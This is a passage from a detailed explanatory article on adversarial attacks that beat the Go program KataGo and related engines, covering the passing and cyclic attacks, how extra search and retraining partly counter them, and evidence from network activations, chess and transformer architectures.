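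Under human scoring, KataGo would have won. Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo follow human customs, which some people suggested were the reason it passed. KataGo had also trained under the rules used in these games at least as often as under any others. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5% and its predicted winning margin averaged 135 points, but it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

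When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15%. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked from 32 visits. A few visits are probably enough to counter the attack because the game can end within a move after a pass, which lets the search reach a final score that does not depend on the network.

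To find out whether KataGo had a deeper weakness, Wang and colleagues prohibited it from passing while it had any legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 games against this defended version. The defence made KataGo slightly weaker (it won 461 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when both used 2,048 visits). It also made KataGo vulnerable in positions where whoever moves first loses stones and should pass instead. One later adversary learned to set up such positions, but it could not beat ordinary KataGo.

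### How a cyclic attack unfolds

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the defended KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, went through one of the adversary's typical games in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White with 600.

White's opening moves were poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own winning chance at over 90%. A strong human would also have preferred Black. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary began to build the bait, a square of four stones that any player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it kept close to the edges and let KataGo control the centre. Pelrine suspects that this made KataGo more willing to ignore later white moves there.

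KataGo's stones enclosed the bait and connected into a loop with white stones inside it. From move 74, the adversary used its apparently dead stones to help build a second ring around the loop. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have broken out at almost any point. Its last chance came at move 189. Pelrine writes that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move, but KataGo played elsewhere. The adversary captured the loop and won by 83.5 points.

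KataGo's estimates show that it detected little of this. In most games it put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before it. In another game, played with 4,096 visits, the estimate swung from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the loop on the next move. The players were fighting a ko at the time, where each side can retake a single stone but must first play elsewhere. Moves elsewhere can delay a capture, so the swings may be an example of the horizon effect, although Wang and colleagues did not investigate their cause.

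The loop is already on the board when the search begins, so the network overrates its safety in nearly every position the search evaluates, and averaging those evaluations doesn't correct the error. The network presumably also assigns a small prior to moves that defend the loop, because they seem to waste a turn.

The adversary used a different strategy earlier in training. After about 220 million steps, it won by surrounding large groups of any shape with many single stones that KataGo could have captured immediately. This worked when KataGo played without search but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on loops. It began to win consistently against KataGo with search only towards 500 million steps, when its traps became inescapable several moves before the capture.

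Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, the adversary had formed a loop or was one stone short of it. In four, it could have captured the loop but failed to, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may have been responding to the danger, but its moves also looked like ordinary ways of finishing a game it was winning.

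### Win rates, cost and general strength

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The third row rules out the passing defence as the cause of KataGo's losses. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 visits or more, so every version in the table that uses search is far beyond human level in ordinary games.

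More search helped KataGo, but very slowly. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, with 95% confidence intervals of about 69% to 91% at one million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million, so the difference between them could be due to chance. KataGo also ran the ten-million-visit search in 1,024 parallel threads, compared with 10 for the smaller search, and more threads usually make a search weaker for the same number of visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost most of its games. In a few selected positions, it did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

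The adversary's search treated KataGo throughout as replying without searching. This worked so well that it suggests KataGo's search seldom changed the moves that mattered. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help and may have made it slightly worse.

Among smaller boards, the adversary formed loops and won only on those that were at least 12 by 12. It tended to win or lose by large margins because it gave up most of the board to set up the trap. In the games shown in *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, it usually beat KataGo with 4,096 visits by more than 100 points, but it lost two games, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

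Training this adversary took about 2,223 days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but these games took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much in the later stages. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move.

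The cyclic adversary beats KataGo even though it is very weak at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player and one of the paper's lead authors, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, also on the project's website, records that Wang beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points. Members of the public played the cyclic adversary online for a month, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games. It was at a disadvantage because it modelled its human opponents as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have made it much stronger.

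### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary also played two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often got its opponents' moves wrong. Wu gave test positions to both programs and to MiniGo, another independent version of AlphaZero, and found that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. This suggests that the programs share the weakness, and that the win rates were low mainly because the attack was fitted to KataGo.

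Pelrine learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move, which even top professionals normally cannot do. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the loop but was too far behind to win. Pelrine also won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start. A top human player with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent.

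The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how a person can carry out the attack. The bait does not need to live, as long as the program's surrounding stones cannot escape to the rest of the board. The attacker then starts filling the surrounding group's liberties, even if the race looks hopeless on a count of liberties. The program often responds with small, non-urgent moves elsewhere, as it does when it is far ahead.

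These wins show that a person can understand the plan, adapt it to different games and use it to beat programs the adversary never trained against. The weakness therefore does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on a subtle pattern of stones that only a computer could find.

### A similar attack on AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta had developed a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They trained adversaries against a copy of AlphaZero that made 800 visits per move. The adversaries' search also used the victim's policy network to predict its replies. An adversary that faced the full 800 visits from the start won about 20% of its games, while one trained as the victim's visits rose in stages from 1 to 800 won around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same graph differently, as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero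 without search and 65% at 800 visits.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked a second version of AlphaZero whose value network was trained on a different target. It won about 77% of its games against the first version, yet lost about 40% of its games against an adversary, twice the weaker version's rate. Choosing between programs by their results against each other can therefore favour the one that is easier to exploit.

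This victim was weaker than KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength was between that of a top-300 player in the world and slightly above that of the best human. The published paper does not describe how the adversary won its games, so those wins may not have involved loops.

### Why loops might mislead the network

Wu's explanation begins with the structure of a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points on the board. Information from farther away has to travel through many layers, which Wu compares to "a game of telephone".

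A network of this kind could learn to count a group's liberties by adding them up along the stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from the stone to its east. It then passes a count of four to the west. Another count travels from west to east in the same way. When both counts reach a stone, adding them to its own liberties gives the correct total for the group. This also works for groups with branches, as long as the stones don't form a loop.

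In a loop, the count never reaches an end. If a loop of 20 stones has six liberties, each next to one stone, a count travelling clockwise has gone round once after 20 layers and reached six. After 40 layers it has gone round twice and reached 12, and a second count has been growing in the other direction. A group close to capture would therefore look very safe. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected points and forget to mark the ones they have visited.

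Small loops, such as the ring of stones around an eye, cause no trouble because they appear in almost every game and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The simple method of counting is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, and self-play provides little reason to learn a more complicated one.

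One forum user objected that KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, because KataGo fails specifically when a large loop is present. Wu had also edited positions so that the surrounding stones still enclosed the group inside but no longer connected back to themselves, and the misjudgment usually disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the loop or shared with the stones inside it.

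The edited positions are good evidence that the loop causes the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that the error comes from a local method combined with too few examples, but acknowledged that the details might be wrong. Later evidence cast doubt on the role of convolution. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that cyclic attacks also beat their transformer program, and they suspect self-play training instead. The rarity of loops in self-play could still explain both cases, since any network may learn a shortcut that works in almost every training game.

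### What the network's activations show

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the error inside KataGo. They compared pairs of positions that differed only in one or two stones, which were moved or recoloured to break the loop. The change barely affected the real state of the game. They then examined the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. A layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

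Two or three channels in layer 26 differed strongly across the whole board depending on whether the loop was complete. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in all three pairs of positions, though less clearly in the pair where the cyclic group was safe. They did not stand out in a control pair where the loop was already broken and the change affected a different stone. These channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on positions with loops.

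This evidence covers only a handful of positions. The error may also begin before layer 26, since the original and retrained networks already differed markedly around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues did not alter the layer 26 channels to see whether KataGo's judgment improved, and the comparison does not show what those channels compute. The comparison is consistent with Wu's account of double counting, but equally consistent with some other error that loops trigger.

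## What more search fixed and what it did not

The cyclic adversary won about 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% when it used ten million. The longer search may have let KataGo see the danger to its loop, but Wang and colleagues list three other possible explanations. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo played without search, so its predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. The adversary had also trained against shorter searches, so KataGo was a less familiar opponent when it searched longer. Finally, KataGo may form fewer loops when it searches more, which would make it lose less often even if it were no better at judging them.

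There is good evidence that the adversary lost some games because it predicted KataGo's moves poorly. An older version won every test game when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but not when it ignored the search. Pelrine also looked at the nine games out of 50 that the final adversary lost to KataGo with one million visits. In five of them, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let the loop escape. When its search simulated KataGo with more visits (between 10 and 100,000, depending on the position), it found the right move in all five. Winning those games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

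### The last chance to save the game

To test KataGo's judgment separately, Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each game, Pelrine found the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play by both sides. The team then had KataGo search that position at larger visit counts and recorded the move it ranked first. The adversary makes no moves in this test, and the loop is already on the board, so none of the three alternative explanations applies.

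| Visits | Winning move ranked first | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, usually by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. The first row shows no successes because KataGo had lost all ten games by playing a wrong move at this budget. With about 300 times as many visits, it solved eight of the ten positions. In one position, though, KataGo preferred the winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and the winning move again at 250,000. The study does not account for random variation between searches, so repeating it might change some of these results.

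Ten positions are a small sample, and they may be easier for a search than most because Pelrine selected them by hand, favouring those with clearly right and wrong moves. The adversary was also an older version, trained for 498 million steps against searches of at most 256 visits, so it had not been trained to set traps that searches of 1,600 or 500,000 visits would miss.

Wang and colleagues also examined six positions from games between the same older adversary and KataGo with 1,600 visits. In each, the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance. KataGo solved none of them with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000, four with 250,000 and five with 500,000. In the sixth, it chose a losing move with one million visits but found the right one with 2.5 million.

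A search may need to look much further than three moves ahead, because that count includes only the delaying moves KataGo played, and the search also has to deal with other threats that could postpone the capture. Three moves alone would not be far for a program that can read a ladder across the board.

### One billion visits

Much more search did not help KataGo in positions from games against the fully trained adversary. Wang and colleagues took five random games that KataGo had lost to this adversary with one million visits per move, and again found KataGo's last chance to win in each. They then gave KataGo one billion visits, roughly a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. It chose a losing move in all five positions. According to the game records on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had lost these games by 97.5 to 189.5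 points.

These five positions were harder than the first ten, since each came from a game in which a search of one million visits had failed. A search budget 1,000 times larger fixed none of them, whereas a 300-fold increase had fixed eight of the first ten. Five positions are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, because zero successes in five attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 50%.

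Wang and colleagues conclude that search is "a valid tool for improving robustness" but will not make a program fully robust on its own. They think more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware. KataGo therefore has only limited inference-compute robustness, the term that *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* uses for overcoming a vulnerability efficiently with extra computation at the time of use.

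### Deeper traps

The final adversary's traps may have been harder to detect because they closed earlier. To measure this, Wang and colleagues counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to the capture of the loop. They sampled 25 of the older adversary's wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million. (They replaced one outlier, a game with an unusually complicated triple ko.)

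| | Older adversary, KataGo with 1,600 visits | Final adversary, KataGo with 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves to capture | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Games with a three-move gap | 6 | 0 |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0143), although its size is uncertain. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training. The final adversary had faced searches of up to 131,072 visits, which would detect many shallow traps, so training would have favored deeper ones. Pelrine's review of games from throughout training supports this, since the attacks that beat KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves.

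Selection may also explain part of the difference. KataGo with ten million visits probably escapes the shallowest traps, so a sample of the adversary's wins leaves those games out. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect cannot be substantial, because the adversary won about three quarters of its games at that budget. But by their own figures, the effect could be fairly large. The reruns suggest that ten million visits would have been enough to escape most or all of the traps in the first sample's six three-move games. Removing those games raises that sample's mean from 6.36 to 7.42, an increase of about half the difference between the two samples.

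### Is the prior or the value network to blame?

Both of the network's outputs are wrong in games like these, since KataGo loses when it plays without search and overrates its winning chances until shortly before the capture. It is less clear which error prevents the search from finding the right move.

A low prior could keep the search from trying the move that saves the loop. By the simplified formula given earlier, a search of 1,600 visits never tries a root move with a prior below about 0.5%. The threshold falls to about 0.03% with 500,000 visits and about 0.0006% with one billion. Never trying the saving move could therefore explain many of the failures at 1,600 visits, but it is less likely to explain all five failures at one billion.

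Low priors deeper in the tree could still matter at that budget. To determine that a move loses, the search must find the adversary's replies that capture the loop, and the policy network may also assign those replies low priors. In the earlier sacrifice example, a line with only two unlikely moves required about 9 billion visits.

The value network could cause the same failures even if the priors were reasonable, because the many good scores it gives a losing move can outweigh the bad scores from the few lines that reach the capture.

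The two errors can also reinforce each other. When the value network gives almost every move about the same winning value for KataGo, the search divides its visits roughly according to the priors. The policy network's priors then largely determine the move, and they are also wrong.

The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they record only which move KataGo ranked first. If KataGo solves a position with 50,000 visits but not with 5,000, the longer search may have tried the saving move for the first time, or it may have followed a losing move far enough to reach the capture.

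A direct test would rerun the same positions with one part of the search changed at a time. The first rerun would give every move the same prior and keep the value network's scores. The second would keep KataGo's priors and replace its leaf evaluations with correct ones. If KataGo solved the positions with far fewer visits in only one rerun, the part changed in that rerun would be the main cause.

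On a full-size board, the first rerun would search very shallowly with a uniform prior and 500,000 visits. With 250 legal moves, there are over 15 million three-move sequences. The rerun could therefore fail even if KataGo's prior were the original problem. A fairer version would raise only the priors of the saving move and the moves that capture the loop.

Correct evaluations would be difficult to obtain for the second rerun. An exact solver can supply them for some local problems. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes one that solved a hard problem within 46,557 nodes, even though a network's value estimates for positions in it were inaccurate. The study suggests that the network had seen too few examples of the rare patterns involved. A fight over a large loop would probably be much harder to solve. Wu found that breaking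 the loop usually removes the misjudgment, so the program could instead approximate the correct evaluation by breaking the loop in a copy of each leaf position and using the copy's score in the search.

### Evidence from chess

No one appears to have published either rerun for KataGo's cyclic positions. The closest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero.

Individual failures of Leela point to different causes. Zhou and Riis describe a position where it missed a forced checkmate after more than one million nodes, and they blame the policy network for guiding the search badly. *Chess AI* (2021) reports another missed checkmate after 60 million nodes, 92.5% of which followed a single wrong move. That move had a prior of 15.8%, compared with 7.4% for the winning move. If the two moves had been evaluated equally, the wrong one would have received only about twice as many visits, so the evaluations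 must have contributed a great deal to the imbalance.

The policy and value outputs of a single network can fail separately. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked AlphaZero's value predictions against the true result in every legal position of a game. In many positions the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. The value errors were larger in positions that training had rarely or never reached.

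Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, changed Leela's prior but not its value network. They studied 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network favoured the right move but the final policy did not. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the final policy usually favoured a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search once with its normal prior and once with a prior read from the second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of puzzles in which Leela played the right first move.

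| Nodes | Normal prior | Prior from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With the normal prior, Leela needed roughly two to three times as many nodes to solve 75% to 86% of the puzzles, but the difference nearly disappeared in longer searches. The value network made this recovery possible because, in 97% of the puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy preferred.

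Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses in training, which typically stopped after about 860 visits. It missed the solution in only 49 puzzles. In most of these, the value network rated the position after the right move as lost, so the search seldom returned to that move. This search evaluates every root move at least once, so a low prior could not have kept the right move from being tried.

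But these puzzles are an easy test of whether search can overcome a bad prior. The median prior of the right move was 16%, far above the tiny priors that cause very long waits. Sandmann and colleagues also included only puzzles in which the policy gave each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50%. The search therefore had to find only one unexpected move, while a cyclic trap in Go may contain several.

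KataGo's value network is badly wrong about large loops, so its failures probably resemble the 49 missed puzzles more than the thousands Leela solved. The value network is therefore more likely to be the main cause. But the chess experiment cannot show how much KataGo's priors add to the problem, especially when the search has to find several unlikely moves in a row.

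## Whether retraining or a new architecture removes the weakness

If KataGo's value network misjudges large loops, the obvious fix is to train it on positions that contain them, which Wu began doing in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the result in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They also trained one program over repeated rounds against new adversaries, and another that used a transformer in place of the convolutional network. All three programs usually beat the original cyclic adversary, but each lost most of its games, at some superhuman search budget, to a new adversary trained to beat it.

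The new adversaries had the same access to their victims as the original and also used 600 visits per move. Each started from an earlier adversary's network instead of random weights, which reduced the computation needed for training. Tseng and colleagues measure this computation in GPU-days, or days on a single V100 graphics processor. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train.

### Starting training games from loops

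At first, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Wu added more positions as Go players found other kinds of loop, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. This training worked against the original adversary. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%).

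Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary further against the May 2023 network, until it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng's team then trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The extra training took 1,098 GPU-days, about 3% of the computation used to train that network. The resulting adversary built almost the same shape inside the loop every time, and the team suspects that KataGo's retraining had left fewer shapes that worked.

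In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, using a larger, oblong loop. It had trained only against searches of 1,024 visits or fewer.

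The large loop also worked against older KataGo networks. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained specifically against that network had won only 27%. That adversary was trained earlier and for much longer but did not find the better attack, so an adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on a program's vulnerability.

Pelrine also reproduced both attacks by hand against the December network. The narrow attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The large loop worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

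### The gift attack

One adversary found a weakness that does not involve loops. It exploits superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position on the board. (Without some rule of this kind, two players could capture and recapture forever.)

KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally recapture immediately, but superko forbids this because it would recreate the position from before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary uses the delay to secure a key point, which saves a group that had looked dead. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule.

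This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network playing at 512 visits. The network needs only about 64 visits to outplay any human. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute in total as training KataGo.

Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when the superko rule changed. Wu attributes this to a blind spot only two or three moves deep, shared by the policy and value networks. The form of the superko rule almost never affects who is winning. Similar shapes also arise in ordinary games through a different order of moves, where the gift is harmless. The network may therefore have learned that the shape is safe and missed the rare exception.

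KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but the recapture only becomes illegal after the adversary has taken the two stones. A search needs to look only a few moves ahead to reach that position, where it can no longer consider the recapture. This is probably why search fixes the error fairly easily, with the adversary's win rate falling sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

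Pelrine could carry out the gift attack when KataGo played without search, but failed repeatedly when it used 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires KataGo to value the gift enough to play it, but not search that part of the board enough to find what follows. These requirements conflict, and balancing them gets harder as the search grows. A cyclic attack is easier in this respect because it benefits whenever KataGo searches less around the loop. The attacker can also get KataGo to make the decisive mistake many moves before the capture.

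Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions, so the flaw had probably gone unnoticed for some time. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Positions with loops made up a very small part of KataGo's training, so the first defence may have been too weak. Tseng and colleagues used far more adversarial games for the second defence. They began with the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

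In each round, KataGo soon won over 95% of its games against the current adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100% and remained vulnerable with very little search. Retraining lowered its ordinary strength at 4,096 visits by about 107 Elo points, which still left it far above human level.

After the ninth round of defence, the team trained the adversary once more. It then won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much computation as training the network it was attacking.

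Every adversary in the series attacked a loop, but the stones inside the loop changed. The second adversary put a very large group there, the adversaries in the middle rounds used a small one, and the seventh and eighth relied on kos. The ninth used a compact diamond. A human would hardly notice the difference, since each variant can be beaten the same way, by capturing the group inside, which has few liberties, before the loop is captured. But KataGo had to learn each variant more or less separately.

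Nine rounds may not have been a full test of this method, because the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as the defence (5,114 GPU-days compared with 282). To save compute, the team stopped some attacks early, and the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight were weak against KataGo when it used even a modest amount of search. KataGo could therefore learn little from them in the rounds that followed.

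The team also trained two adversaries that had never faced the intermediate versions of KataGo. One, which tends to leave stones in atari (one move from capture), won 81% of games at 512 visits after using less than 5% as much computation as its victim, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The other, which begins by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5% over the same increase in visits.

Both adversaries searched slightly more than KataGo did at 512 visits, but this was not the main reason they won. With 64 visits, the passing adversary did as well as with 600, and the atari adversary still won more than half its games.

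### Measuring how much search helps

Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as how fast a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more. For a set of adversaries, they define it as the slowest of these rates.

The team uses self-play as a baseline for judging whether the program's win rate against an adversary rises slowly with more search. The program plays a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed while its own budget grows, which shows how much extra search normally helps against an opponent of its own strength. If the win rate against the adversary rises much more slowly than in self-play, the extra search is not correcting the mistakes that the adversary exploits.

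The published win rates allow a rough version of this comparison. The last column of the table shows the average change in win rate, converted to Elo points, per doubling of the victim's budget.

| Adversary | Victim | Win rate at smaller budget | Win rate at larger budget | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow loop | December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 | 70 points |
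| Large loop | May 2024 network | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 points |
| Final adversary of the series | KataGo after nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 points |
| Atari | KataGo after nine rounds | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 points |
| Passing | KataGo after nine rounds | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 points |

According to KataGo's page for volunteers who help train it, doubling the program's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 points in ordinary play. That estimate applies to searches of several hundred visits, and the gain usually shrinks as searches get longer. Tseng's transformer program, for example, gained an estimated 111 points between 32,768 and 65,536 visits. Even compared with that smaller gain, more search helped unusually little against the first three adversaries, though it helped at least as much against the last two as in ordinary games.

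The team's curves support the same conclusion. None of the defended programs had strong inference-compute robustness against the best adversaries, but all did fairly well against some others, including the gift and atari adversaries.

The atari attack is also a cyclic attack, so the presence of a loop does not determine whether search helps. The depth of the trap may matter more. In a published example, the adversary threatens to cut a connection in KataGo's loop. KataGo defends the connection by filling the loop's last liberty, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. KataGo could instead have captured one of the many stones in atari. Search can find a mistake like this much sooner than one that is punished dozens of moves later.

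The team did not establish why only some adversaries found attacks that still work against long searches. The atari adversary and the final one in the series both trained against searches of at most 512 visits, yet only the final one still won at 65,536 visits. The final adversary had trained for longer and started from a network that already exploited loops. But the passing adversary also started from such a network, and its attack weakened as searches grew longer.

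The atari and passing adversaries progressed slowly late in training, but they may not have reached a limit. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against long searches.

### Why KataGo does not learn the general rule

KataGo could still misjudge a loop after training on thousands of captured ones. Wu's explanation is that fights over loops vary enormously. A loop may be large or small and may have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or unsettled. The fight may be a race for liberties between the loop and an outside group, an attempt to make eyes for the loop, or both, and it may include kos.

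Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, and some are difficult even for professionals, but self-play produces them constantly. It produces large loops very rarely, and KataGo applies little of what it learns from ordinary races to them. As a result, KataGo makes many separate errors in positions with large loops. An adversary finds one or two of these errors more or less by accident, then specialises in them because it gains nothing by looking for others. Training KataGo on the adversary's games corrects those errors but leaves most of the others.

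Retraining gives some protection against adversaries not used in the training. The narrow-loop adversary, trained against the December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the KataGo network that had been through nine rounds of retraining without playing it. KataGo's resistance to this adversary improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. The final adversary of the series transferred better. It had not been trained against the December network, but it won 66% of its games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

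### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu linked the weakness to the way a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. A transformer can relate any part of the board to any other in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program, which lost to the flying dagger, through self-play for 563 GPU-days, using nearly the same methods as KataGo. They estimate that at 65,536 visits the program is slightly stronger than any human.

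The original adversary had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% against the program at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did well against a small convolutional network trained as a control, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

For both kinds of network, stronger versions were more vulnerable to the original adversary. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which suggests that the transformer may be slightly more robust.

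The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, which suggests that its weakness didn't come simply from having too few layers (16) to analyse a larger board. It also misjudged an 11-by-11 position that the team constructed by hand. With 512 visits, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, although Black was ahead. When the team changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

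A network that places transformer blocks between convolutional ones has given more encouraging results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this network, ResTNet, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained ResTNet and a purely convolutional network, each with ten blocks, on a million games between highly ranked human players on the Go server Tygem. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a loop. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games and ResTNet lost 23.9%.

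ResTNet also predicted who would own the stones in the loop more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.07 compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. The predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a network that always predicted 0, meaning "uncertain", would score about 1. ResTNet was therefore no better on average than a constant prediction of 0, and the convolutional network strongly favored the wrong owner for many loops.

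Since both networks learned from the same games, the difference is good evidence that architecture affects how well a program handles loops. It is much weaker evidence that ResTNet would withstand attack, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and could not adapt to ResTNet. An unadapted adversary rarely beat Tseng's transformer either. Ju and colleagues leave tests with other adversarial strategies to future work. They also trained their full-size Go networks on human games, so their experiment does not show whether ResTNet would develop the same weakness through self-play.

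### KataGo since May 2024

No one appears to have published an attack on a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so the current program's resistance to a new cyclic adversary is unknown. Starting in May 2024, larger networks replaced the design that Tseng's team attacked, and a still larger one began generating self-play games in April 2026. According to its release notes, KataGo 1.16.5 added experimental support for training transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has since released transformer networks and that they misread complicated fights less often.

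These improvements may help with loops, but playing strength is a poor guide to whether the weakness is gone. The May 2024 network was stronger than its predecessors and had nearly five times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network, but it still lost to an adversary trained for an extra 293 GPU-days. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the problems that Go programs still struggle with.

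### Whether more attacks would be enough

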